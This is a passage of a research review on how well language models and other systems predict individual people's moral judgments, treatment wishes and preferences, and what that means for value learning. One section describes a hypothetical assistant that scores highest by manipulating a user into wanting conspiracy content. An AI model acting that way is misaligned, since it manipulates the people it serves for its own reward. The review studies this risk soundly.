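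The correlation fell partly because people's average ratings for the new versions lay closer together, which lowers a correlation even if the errors stay the same size. But the errors also grew. The average gap between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's rose from 0.9 points to 2.8. For example, the model rated running in a marathon to win at −3.9, while people's average rating was 1.2.

Some of the new versions are also very odd, such as one in which a man stops his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens. The instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake; otherwise, a model might reasonably have treated an odd phrase as a typing error. People disagreed more about the new versions than about the originals, so even a perfect prediction of the averages would have been a poorer guide to what any one person said.

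These results show that a high correlation on published scenarios doesn't guarantee a high correlation on new ones. They are weaker evidence about current models, because all four models tested are old by the standards of late 2026 and newer ones may easily distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". Researchers would have to repeat the test to find out. Even if newer models do read the scenarios more accurately, that could only bring their answers closer to people's average judgments.

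### Kidney patients and coin flips

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, had language models choose between kidney patients and compared their choices with human answers from earlier studies. They tested five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) and four from 2025 (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B).

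In the first comparison, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers asked each model the same 14 questions 60 times. Among people, 17% of answers went against the majority's choice, so always predicting the majority's choice would be right 83% of the time. Among the models, the share of minority answers ranged from 0.2% for Llama to 6.2% for Claude.

This comparison is debatable because 60 answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than like answers from 60 people. Boerstler and colleagues' participants also usually made the same choice when they judged the same pair of patients repeatedly, so the models' consistency is not so unusual by that standard. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating a model as a population. Many users may consult the same system, and its answers would give them one view where people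 hold several. For prediction, the result supports Dillion and colleagues' warning that running one model many times does not produce a varied sample of people.

A second comparison used eight imaginary patients who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A group of 289 people had judged all 28 possible pairs. Every model agreed with them about which two patients should have the highest priority and which two the lowest. But people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the reverse.

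Several models based every choice on one feature. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama always chose the patient who rarely drank. People made trade-offs between features. For example, they usually favored younger patients but could prefer an older patient to a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. So a model can agree with people about each feature separately and still predict the wrong choice when features conflict.

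The third comparison used the pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' studies. The models matched people on the easy pairs but often chose the less popular patient on the controversial ones. They gave more weight to years of life gained and to working hours, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity.

A model of the average is clearly wrong if it picks the patient fewer people chose. This error matters much less for predicting individuals when people are almost evenly split, as they were on one of these pairs.

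Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used this option in all kinds of scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude used it the most of any model, though much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with a statement such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

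Someone may choose a coin flip without finding the two patients equally deserving. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may be reluctant to take responsibility for the choice. If so, a model might need to represent that reluctance separately from how equally deserving the person finds the patients.

### Training on other people's kidney choices

Without further training, a language model's preferences can differ from people's, so Dickerson and colleagues tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They used choices by 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained four models on each person's first 30 choices and had them predict the last 10.

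This test scores predictions of individual answers, unlike the correlations with average ratings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four models (Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 14B from 2025) were right 54% to 58% of the time before training and 69% to 77% afterwards. Qwen3 14B did best, but a decision tree trained on the same choices reached 78%. The language models' general knowledge therefore gave them no advantage over a simple statistical model when a short list of features described each patient.

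The models learned from everyone's choices together, and the question did not identify who was answering, so the population ceiling limits their scores. Models that Cousins and colleagues fitted to one person at a time predicted about 90% of that person's kidney choices, though those participants gave far more answers and judged different pairs. Dickerson and colleagues also showed a language model a few of a person's earlier choices, but this did not recover that person's preferences.

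When the choices included a coin flip, the best language model's accuracy was 66%. Fine-tuning made the models choose the coin flip more often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than three quarters of the flips that people made. So a model can learn roughly how often people are undecided without learning when a particular person will be.

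### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduce Centaur, a language model that they say can predict human behavior in any experiment that someone can describe in words. They built it by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

Each transcript in Psych-101 covers one person's whole session. For example, a transcript from a gambling experiment gives the instructions, then each slot machine the person chose and the points they won or lost. Centaur learned to predict each choice from everything earlier in the transcript. The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

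Centaur's main score is based on the probability it assigned to each choice made by the 10% of participants whom the researchers excluded from its training data. The typical probability, converted from the reported log-likelihoods, was 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama without the extra training, and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The experiments offered different numbers of options, so 50% is not the chance level.

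Centaur predicts an individual's choices using that person's earlier ones, so it has the first nineteen as input when it predicts the twentieth. This gives it an important advantage over the psychologists' models, which used one set of parameters for everybody and so could not adjust to each person in the same way. Some of Centaur's lead may come from that adjustment rather than from a better general account of how people choose.

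The researchers could estimate a noise ceiling for two experiments, and Centaur scored well above it in both. They attribute this to Centaur's use of context, which a ceiling based only on the question doesn't account for.

Psych-101 consists largely of experiments on learning and decision-making. The researchers tested Centaur on moral decisions outside this training data, using answers from the Moral Machine. They report that Centaur captured people's behavior well in this and five other new experiments, while smaller models and those without the extra training did so less consistently. The article's text gives no separate figure for the moral test, so it is unclear how Centaur compares with Agrawal and colleagues' network.

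### Criticisms of Centaur

In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (2025), O'Grady reports that several cognitive scientists doubt that Centaur mimics how people think and that its results will generalize. Whether it mimics human thinking matters less for prediction, since a model can predict a person's answer without reaching it the same way. Whether its results generalize matters a great deal, because a system that advises people will face dilemmas that no experiment has covered.

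When Schröder and colleagues reworded the scenarios, Centaur's correlation with people fell about as far as Llama's, which supports the second objection. Training on millions of human choices did not help. This is a fair test of the claim that Centaur works for any experiment described in words. It is weaker evidence of how well Centaur predicts individuals, because the test used average ratings and didn't give Centaur a participant's earlier answers.

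The developers' results answer part of the criticism. Versions of Llama that others had fine-tuned for following instructions or for reasoning predicted people's behavior no better than the original model, so extra training alone does not explain Centaur's improvement. The developers also looked for signs that Llama had memorized the Psych-101 experiments and found none.

A follow-up study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), collected a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 people. Centaur showed an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in Centaur's training data. This modest gain is evidence that its training carries over to new tasks, but it is an average across many kinds of task, so it doesn't show that Centaur would do better on reworded moral scenarios.

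### Assistants predict people less well than the models they come from

The follow-up study is also relevant to the other results in this section, because most of them come from models that companies had trained to be useful assistants. Companies first train a base model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it further, for example to follow instructions or to reason correctly.

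Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted individual people's responses better. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason.

Part of the explanation may be that assistants are too sure of a single answer, as in the kidney study. But overconfidence alone should not change which answer a model rates most likely, and the post-trained models were also less accurate. Post-training must therefore also change some of the predicted answers. The researchers suggest that it teaches models to give correct answers where people typically make mistakes.

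The gap grew in newer versions of Qwen trained to follow instructions, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 (2024) and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 (2024) to 0.13 in Qwen3 (2025) and 0.16 in Qwen3.5 (2026), while the base models kept improving. A newer assistant therefore doesn't necessarily predict people better, even if it picks up more of a scenario's details. The effects are small, though, and are averaged over many domains. The data include Moral Machine choices, but most of the experiments don't involve morality.

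Binz and colleagues also tested a popular way of making a language model imitate a particular person. Before each transcript, they added details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. Across models, the effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Background information also added little to predictions of individual answers in the Moral Machine and Reddit studies.

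## Simulating a particular person from interviews and surveys

Some researchers have given language models a person's answers to hundreds of survey questions, or the transcript of a two-hour interview, rather than a few background details. They call the result a simulation, an agent or a digital twin of that person.

### What the model knows about the person

Researchers usually leave the model unchanged. They put a description of the person at the start of the prompt, add a question, and ask the model to answer as that person would. Some also fine-tune a model on descriptions of many people and their answers, so that it learns how the two are related.

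If the description contains only demographics, the model has to predict the same answers for Anna as for everyone else of her age, gender and politics. Her earlier answers give the model information specific to her, which is especially useful if they concern a similar subject. An interview can reveal things that no questionnaire covered, but it may not cover the issue on which the model has to predict her judgment.

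A value profile is a short description of what someone cares about, which a language model can write from a few of that person's answers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) measured how much useful information these profiles and other descriptions give a model that predicts the person's ratings. The profiles gave more than demographics did, and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the answers they were based on. The person could also read and correct their profile. The 70% is the share of the answers' useful information that the profile keeps, not the accuracy of the predictions, so if the answers improve predictions only slightly, the profile will too.

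*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) introduced a much larger test, built on the World Values Survey. It turns the answers of 93,279 people from more than 70 countries into plain statements, so a model can read some of a person's statements and predict others. The survey's 253 questions became 929 statements in a detailed version (nearly four options per question) and 567 in a simpler one (about two). Random guesses are right far more often in the simpler version, so scores from the two are not comparable. Respondents take the survey only once, so the data can't show how consistent each person is.

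### A thousand interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI interviewer to speak with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, with questions about people's life stories and their views on issues such as race and policing, and it generated follow-up questions. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

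GPT-4o predicted each participant's answers from their transcript. It was right on 69% of the survey questions, compared with 27% for random guessing. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 81% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by this retest agreement gives the study's headline figure, a "normalized accuracy" of 85%.

Retest agreement is a lower bound on the individual ceiling, so 85% is the most favorable reading. For questions with several options, the ceiling can be as high as the square root of the agreement rate, which is 90% here, and the simulations would then have reached 76% of that ceiling. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalized accuracy of 71%.

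In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped 27 questions that were too similar to the interview questions. The table covers 132 of the remaining 150, for which they also report the score from always predicting the sample's most common answer. Completeness uses that score as its baseline and is given as a range because the ceiling could be from 79% to 89%.

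| Information about the person | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 57.2% | 73% | 0% |
| Demographics | 58.6% | 74% | 4–6% |
| Short self-description | 57.8% | 73% | 2–3% |
| Other survey answers | 68.0% | 86% | 34–50% |
| Interview | 68.2% | 87% | 35–51% |
| Interview and survey answers | 71.8% | 91% | 46–68% |
| Own answers two weeks later | 78.8% | 100% | |

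Predicting the most common answer for every participant would score 73% on the normalized scale. Simulations that used both interviews and surveys closed roughly half to two thirds of the gap between that score and the ceiling, so they clearly captured something about individuals. Simulations based on demographics closed almost none of it.

Most of the interview was unnecessary for predicting answers to the 150 questions. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random, and it was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary.

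A language model isn't always necessary either. The researchers trained decision trees to predict each answer from the person's demographics and other survey answers. When trained on about 840 other people's answers to the same question, the trees scored 72.6%, almost the same as the 72.8% for simulations with both sources. When trained on 100 people's answers, they scored 66.9%. The language model's advantage is therefore greatest on questions that few people have answered.

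Three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of this kind, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### Moral attitudes and behavior

The overall score combines very different kinds of question. Park and colleagues report separate results for 30 questions on social and moral attitudes and 35 on facts and behaviors:

| Information about the person | Social and moral attitudes | Facts and behaviors |
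|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 61% | 65% |
| Interview | 65% | 80% |
| Other survey answers | 68% | 76% |
| Interview and survey answers | 69% | 81% |
| Own answers two weeks later | 79% | 85% |

The interview improved on demographics alone by 15 points for facts and behaviors but by only 4 for moral and social attitudes. This makes sense because people telling their life story usually mention whether they are married but may never say what they think about assisted dying. The interview's overall benefit is therefore a poor guide to how well it would predict moral answers.

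Other survey answers helped more with moral attitudes, but perhaps only because some of the questions are similar. The survey has seven questions about when abortion should be legal. A simulation that predicted the answer to one of them could still use the person's answers to others, because the researchers removed only the questions they were asking at the time.

A stricter exploratory test in the 2024 version removed all answers in the same category as the question, and the simulations' normalized accuracy was 76%, well below the 85% for interviews. In the revision, survey answers did about as well as interviews, even with the older GPT-4o. This suggests that much of the survey answers' value probably comes from closely related questions, which may not exist for a new kind of moral dilemma.

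High accuracy on a moral question can also come from predicting the most common answer for nearly everyone. On one question about suicide, GPT-4o was right 75% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 85%, the same as the headline figure. But its predictions correlated with people's answers at only 0.05, so it could barely predict who would give the less common answer. On whether abortion should be legal for any reason, its accuracy was similar, at 79%, but the correlation was 0.56.

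The economic games test behavior, such as sharing money with a stranger or contributing to a common pool, instead of opinions. The 2024 version reports a correlation of 0.66 between predicted and actual choices, calculated across the five games for each person. A model can achieve this just by predicting more giving in the games where people generally give more. When the researchers compared people within the same game, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12.

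Claude Opus 5.5 did no better at predicting how fairly or cooperatively people would act in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions from two-hour interviews and a long questionnaire were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and predicting that participants would repeat their own earlier choices gave an error of 0.21.

### Digital twins and new questions

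*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) provides a dataset for building digital twins from questionnaires alone. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The first twins built from it were 72% accurate on held-out questions, but that test did not compare them with simulations given only demographics.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which made that comparison, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation, which together measured 164 outcomes. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it answer the new questions in that person's place. Accuracy here gives partial credit for near misses, and the correlation compares different people's answers to the same question.

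| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None (same prompt for everyone) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The extra answers raised accuracy by 0.2 points over demographics, which was not statistically significant. They raised the correlation to 0.20, but that accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, compared with 2% for demographics.

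Peng and colleagues show with an example how the correlation can improve without the accuracy improving. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while their digital twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins get the order right. Knowing the order could help a researcher who wants to find out which people feel less in control, but not a system that has to act on one person's answer.

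Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results, and Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1. The best setup reached a correlation of 0.23. Correlations were higher on questions about conflict and helping others, and lower where one answer was more socially acceptable. The lower correlations are a concern for moral questions, which often have a more socially acceptable answer.

Personal information helped much more in Park and colleagues' study. A likely explanation is that their survey simulations predicted answers from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues' twins predicted opinions about hiring algorithms from personality and reasoning tests. The newer model does not explain the difference, because the same information improved GPT-4o's predictions almost as much.

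*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that twins predicted personality, which questionnaires cover well, much better when they had a person's other answers. Correlations with people's scores on five personality traits were 0.20 to 0.45 for twins that had only demographics and 0.49 to 0.83 for twins that had all of the person's other answers.

Language models can fail to use what should be the most relevant information for predicting a person's response to a moral dilemma, which is their choices in similar dilemmas. Seeing 20 of a person's earlier choices between kidney patients barely helped the language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, so the choices did contain useful information.

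### What a patient would have wanted

Hospitals already rely on such predictions when patients are too ill to decide for themselves. Doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have chosen. To measure how accurate surrogates are, researchers describe an imagined illness to healthy people or to patients who can still decide, and ask which treatments they would want. They also ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers.

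David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 predictions, mostly about life-sustaining treatment. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time, and those chosen by patients did no better than legally assigned next of kin. A later review of similar studies, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71%.

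It is less clear whether talking about the patient's wishes helps. The 2006 review found no significant benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But in one study of 50 pairs in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

Like other accuracy scores, these need a baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gives enough detail to calculate one for 200 pairs who considered four decisions after an imagined stroke:

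| Decision | Surrogates | Always predicting the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates did worse than the simple rule every time, even though they knew the patients personally. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule requires knowing what most patients want, and the surrogates didn't have that data. An algorithm could have it, so Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what people with the patient's demographic characteristics usually want.

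Critics objected that such a prediction doesn't respect the patient as an individual, because it isn't based on the patient's own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing to fine-tune a language model on information from or about the patient. The model would predict what the patient would choose, and surrogates and doctors could consider that prediction. Others have suggested that the model could draft a person's advance directive, the document that records treatment wishes, so that the person could correct it while still able to.

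A full personalised patient preference predictor doesn't yet exist. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they are still working on a prototype. As evidence that one is feasible, they cite an accuracy of about 85% for Park and colleagues' simulations. But that figure is the raw accuracy, 69%, divided by how consistently participants repeated their own answers when retested. Using interviews alone, even the newer model reached only 65% on social and moral attitudes.

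The closest real test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographics, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third used more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate on held-out data.

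The significance of 70.6% accuracy depends on how many people want resuscitation. If 70% do, predicting "yes" for everyone would be almost as accurate, but if half do, the model is much more accurate than that. The result also comes from models trained on survey data, not a language model trained on one patient's writings. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on treatment decisions, but with 50 synthetic patients that researchers had generated from real cancer patients' answers.

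Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor would have no good use. If the patient's messages and posts show what the patient wanted, people can read them directly. Otherwise, the model can only make a plausible guess from what similar people want.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that a model can infer something about a person that is neither written down nor typical of the person's group. Claude judged that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. When simulations given both interviews and survey answers differed from the demographic prediction, the simulations were right 64% of the time and the demographic prediction about a quarter of the time. Nobody has yet shown that a model can make such inferences about treatment decisions, and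 Marchegiani's worry remains serious for the half of the questions where the interview gave no basis for an answer.

A patient's wishes may also change after the model's information about them was collected. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. If this meant that 70% of yes-or-no answers stayed the same, the best possible accuracy in predicting a later answer would be between 70% and 82%. Most studies of surrogates avoid this problem because they compare the prediction with what the patient says at about the same time.

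## What limited accuracy means for value learning and personalization

Value learning means inferring people's values from their choices or judgments so that an AI system can act on those values. A system can learn a person's values well even when the person's inconsistency limits how well it can predict their next answer. Similarly, someone who has tossed a bent coin ten thousand times may know almost exactly how often it lands heads. If it does so 86% of the time, they will still mispredict about 14% of tosses by always guessing heads.

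### What inconsistent answers reveal

Researchers usually get from answers to values by assuming that people choose noisily but tend to choose what they value more. If Anna places values U_A and U_B on two options, the probability that she chooses A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(U_A-U_B)}}$$

where β, as before, measures how closely her choices follow her values. If she chooses A 86% of the time, β(U_A − U_B) is about 1.8. If she chooses C over D only 60% of the time, the corresponding figure is 0.4, so her preference for A over B is more than four times as strong. Had she chosen A and C every time, we would know what she prefers in each pair but not which preference is stronger.

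We can also use the equation to predict which option Anna will choose in pairs she hasn't been shown. If A leads B by 1.8 and B leads E by 0.9, then A leads E by 2.7, and she should choose A over E about 94% of the time.

More data make these estimates more precise. The standard error of the 1.8 estimate is about 0.64 after 20 answers about A and B, and about 0.09 after 1,000.

### When the noise model is wrong

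Anna's answers determine only the product of β and the difference in value. If β is 1 and A is worth 1.8 more than B, she chooses A 86% of the time. She also chooses A 86% of the time if β is −1 and B is worth 1.8 more than A, which would mean she usually picks the option she values less. Her choices fit both descriptions equally well, even though the second is a strange way to describe a person.

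Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function, which contains the person's values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's reasoning errors. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. The same behavior could therefore come from a person who values what they do and plans perfectly, one who values the opposite and always chooses the worst action available, or one who values nothing and acts that way regardless.

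Preferring the simplest explanation probably doesn't identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the three odd explanations are among the simplest, because each requires little more than a description of the behavior itself. A realistic account of someone's values and biases is probably longer, and reversing both the values and the planner gives an account of about the same length. This part of the argument is less strict than the first, because program length depends on the programming language.

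The result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do, so more data can't solve the problem. Without further assumptions, a system that acts on its best guess about someone's values could make a mistake at least half as bad as the worst one possible. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. People must therefore share some assumptions about how values lead to behavior, and a designer could build these into the system.

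Assuming that people usually choose what they value more rules out the reversed values. Smaller systematic errors are harder to handle. If Anna tends to favor patients of her own age, that could be something she values or a bias she would want to correct. The noisy-choice equation treats only random lapses as errors, so a system that uses it will count the whole tendency as a value.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated how much such mistakes matter. Each simulated person had to choose between candidates who differed in five features. When the person had a clear preference, they followed the noisy-choice equation. When they were undecided, they settled the matter in some other way, but the learner still assumed that they were following the equation. The researchers then used the learned weights to choose among five candidates, and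 measured the loss as a share of the gap in value between the best and worst candidates:

| What the simulated person does when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Decides by the most important feature that separates the two | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chooses the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were quite inaccurate, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but decisions based on them were nearly as good on average as decisions based on the true weights. So a system can usually make acceptable choices for someone even when its estimate of what they care about is wrong. Because of the worst cases, this is still a risk in high-stakes decisions.

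Some values concern a whole policy rather than single cases. For example, a person may want self-driving cars not to harm one group disproportionately, and what this implies for one accident depends on what the cars do in others. Flanigan and Si prove that answers about single cases carry no information about the most extreme values of this kind, however many questions a system asks.

### What personalization costs

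Personalization means fitting a system to one user's values instead of a group's. For everyday dilemmas, a personal model trained on about 200 of someone's answers was roughly 3 percentage points more accurate than a group model. For kidney choices, the gain was probably less than 20 points, with about 230 answers per person in the larger study.

At those rates, the first system would have to make more than 6,000 decisions before the mistakes it avoided outnumbered the questions it had asked. The second would need at least 1,100. This comparison gives a wrong decision the same weight as having to answer a question, which may be reasonable for an assistant that sorts messages but is clearly unreasonable for a system that allocates kidneys. Personalization is therefore easiest to justify where mistakes are serious or the system will make many decisions for the same person.

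Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tested personal models with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from donors to organizations such as food pantries. In a one-hour first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should receive a donation. The resulting models predicted 82% of held-out answers for the eight participants who did not complete the later stages.

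Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) report in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that models of many other participants, who answered up to 100 questions, were right roughly 90% of the time. The comparison is loose because the participants were different people, some of whom had more time to work out their views. In general, halving the random error in a person's estimated weights takes about four times as many answers. Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of questions per person realistic and hundreds burdensome.

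### Why errors gather on close cases

Under the noisy-choice equation, even an ideal predictor is wrong half the time when a person values two options equally, but only 12% of the time when β(U_A − U_B) is 2. A model with imperfect weights makes further errors when the options are close in value, because only then can a small mistake reverse their order. If a system's estimates of this difference are typically off by 0.6, it will rank the wrong option first 31% of the time when the true difference is 0.3, but only about 0.1% of the time when it is 1.8.

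If the noise model is right, these mistakes do the person little harm, since the two options are worth almost the same to them. This helps explain why the average losses in the simulations were so small. But a choice can also be close because strong considerations point in opposite directions. Flanigan and Si give the example of choosing between one's mother and a thousand other people. Someone who hesitates over that choice still thinks it matters which option is chosen.

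Asking a question again is one way to handle close cases, but it works best when the person's answer is already fairly settled. If Anna gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time. If she gives it only 55% of the time, the majority of three will match it just 57% of the time, and reaching 90% would take more than 150 answers.

A system can also leave some decisions to the person. If half of the cases are 99% predictable and the other half 73%, a system that decides only the first half will be right in 99% of the cases it decides, compared with 86% if it decided them all. But the person must make the other half of the decisions, and the system must be able to identify the less predictable cases. The personal models of everyday dilemmas would have been poor at this, because their uncertainty was only weakly related to how divided people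 were.

### Letting people say they are undecided

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people don't have to choose. They presented 62 people with 15 choices between kidney patients and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. Another 60 people had to choose a patient every time. The first group flipped a coin in 30% of cases.

Many people who flip a coin to decide between two patients must have a preference that they would rather not act on. If they flipped only when they considered the patients equal, forcing them to choose would split their votes evenly. Instead, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient, assuming that the people who could flip a coin and those who had to choose were otherwise alike. For example, when one patient has three drinks a week and the other has four, most people flip a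 coin if they can, but they overwhelmingly choose the first patient if they have to choose.

McElfresh and colleagues then built models of several possible reasons for indecision. In each, a person gives a score S to each of the three responses, and higher scores make a response more likely:

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}+e^{S_{\text{coin}}}}$$

In the simplest model, each patient's score is their lead over the other, and the coin's score is fixed. If that score is 1, the person flips the coin 58% of the time when the patients are equal and 12% of the time when one leads by 3. In other models, people flip a coin because both patients are deserving, because neither is, or because neither is better in every respect.

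The researchers fitted these models to 20 answers from each of 106 people and tested them on another 20 from each. The model in which the patients are too close was best for 27% of people, and the one in which both are deserving for 21%. A small neural network was best for 28% but did badly for many others. It typically gave a probability of 96% to the answers it was trained on and 32% to the held-out ones, which is about the same as guessing at random.

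The best indecision model predicted answers only slightly better than a standard choice model, typically giving held-out answers a probability of 44% rather than 41%. People's reasons for indecision matter more for deciding what a system should do than for prediction. A person who finds two patients equal may not mind which one a system picks, while a person who finds both deserving may object to any system that picks without a lottery.

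Undecided answers can also reduce the number of questions a system has to ask. An "undecided" answer means that the considerations on each side roughly cancel out for that person, which can narrow down their weights more than knowing only which side they chose. In one of Flanigan and Si's simulations, a learner that used such answers had estimated the weights accurately after about 25 questions. After 100, its error was 0.014 on a scale that runs up to 2, compared with 0.16 for forced choices and 0.34 for a learner that discarded undecided answers.

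These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, and the learner picked the most informative questions. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "undecided" just to avoid the effort of deciding.

### Which answer should count

When a person's answers change, as they often did in the kidney studies, a system has to choose which ones to target. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible targets in settings where the system can also influence what people want. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some.

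One reason to follow Alice's latest answer is that today's Alice has to live with the decision, and overruling her would be disrespectful. But her latest answer may be a momentary lapse. A system that aims for approval at each moment can also score higher by changing what the person wants. In another of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would come to want them if he saw them. Showing him one scores -100 points the first time and +100 each time after that, so over three or more rounds the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Sticking to a person's first answer avoids changing Bob, but it would also hold people to views they have good reason to abandon.

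An advantage of using a person's most considered answer is that reflection can remove errors. Lee and colleagues designed their process with this in mind. After the first set of questions, participants wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models. When 15 participants compared the two kinds of model, 10 felt that the one learned from their answers represented them better, and 5 preferred the rules they had written. But somebody has to decide what counts as careful reflection, and a later answer isn't necessarily a more considered one. In the repeated trolley study, few of the changed ratings came from people who said they had reconsidered. A system designed to please people in retrospect also has an incentive to persuade them that whatever it did was right.

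Averaging someone's answers cancels out lapses, so it is the best choice when the answers vary by chance around a stable view. It works badly when the view has changed, because the average is then a compromise the person may never have accepted.

The right target therefore depends on why the answers changed, which may not be clear from the answers alone. Asking again after a week or two would help identify lapses, but not changes the system caused, because manipulated preferences can last too. For such cases, Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that lets a system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing. They conclude that all eight targets either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious.

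### When combining people cancels their errors

A system that serves a whole community may not need an accurate model of each member. Noothigattu and colleagues estimated 23 weights for each of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, based on the visitor's answers. They then averaged the weights into one model that could choose between any outcomes a car might face. Each visitor had given only about 14 answers, so the individual estimates were noisy, but the researchers believe that averaging cancels out much of the noise.

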